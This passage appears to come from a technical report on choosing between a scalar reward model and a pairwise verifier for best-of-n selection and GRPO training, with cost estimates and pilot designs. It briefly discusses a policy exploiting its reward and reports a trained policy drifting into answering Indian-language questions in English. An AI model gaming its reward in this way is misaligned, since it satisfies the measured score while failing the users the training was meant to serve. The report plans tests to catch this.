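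**Best-of-n selection.** A live service samples 16 responses to each request and shows the user one. The scalar model can score all 16 for less than a cent. A knockout tournament with the verifier needs 15 comparisons and costs about 8 cents. It takes at least 80 seconds because its four rounds must run in sequence. At the lower token prices in the example, the difference in cost would pay for about 30 more candidates. The scalar model is the better choice for this service. For a long document that nobody needs immediately, the scalar model could pick a shortlist of four and the verifier could make the final choice.

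Benchmark scores are a fair but imprecise guide for best-of-n selection. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results is 0.87, but it drops to 0.65 among 14 stronger models for which Malik and colleagues published both numbers. In a small pilot, Huang and colleagues had ten evaluators pick the best of four responses to 100 prompts from two other legal benchmarks. The evaluators ranked in almost the same order as on LEGALREWARDBENCH, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the top three were within 0.3 points of one another, and the weakest scalar model did slightly worse than taking a single response without selection.

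The team's pilot can be about as small. It needs 200 real requests with 46 candidates each. The scalar model would choose among all 46 and the verifier among the first 16, at about the same cost. People or an automatic check would then grade both choices and one random response, with their sources hidden. The scalar model's low price matters only if its choices are clearly better than the random ones.

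The team plans to train a policy with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. Scoring all the responses with the scalar model would cost about $36, while using the verifier to compare every pair of responses to the same prompt would cost about $1,500. The most relevant row in the table for this use is accuracy on the policy's own responses, where the verifier leads by 9 points. The scalar model is also a risky choice because it comes from a different line of models than the policy.

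The verifier is the better first candidate, with each response's number of wins in its group as the reward. Wang and colleagues, whose experiments favoured win counts, argue that generative models learn to predict which response is better but do not learn to produce token probabilities that serve as scores. The scalar model should remain in the pilot, though, because those experiments did not test its ranks as a reward.

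The pilot trains the same starting policy in three short runs on 500 prompts, using the verifier's win counts as the reward in one run, the scalar model's scores in another and the scalar model's ranks in the third. Judging for the verifier's run would cost about $76. People then compare the trained policies' answers to 200 new prompts without knowing which policy produced each answer. A win rate from 200 comparisons has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the pilot will reveal only large differences. One run should continue well past the planned length to show whether the policy starts exploiting its reward.

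The team should also test abilities that the reward does not measure, because a pilot that tracks only the reward would miss any damage to them. Raj and colleagues trained a judge that beat a model nine times its size on RM-Bench, but optimizing a policy against it displaced other capabilities, and restoring 81 per cent of what was lost took another round of training. In a separate run with automatically checked rewards, nothing required the policy to answer in the language requested, and the share of questions in Indian languages that it answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent.

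If the policy trained on the scalar model's ranks does about as well as the one trained on the verifier's ranks and passes the same tests, the team should use the scalar model, because judging with it costs roughly one-fortieth as much.
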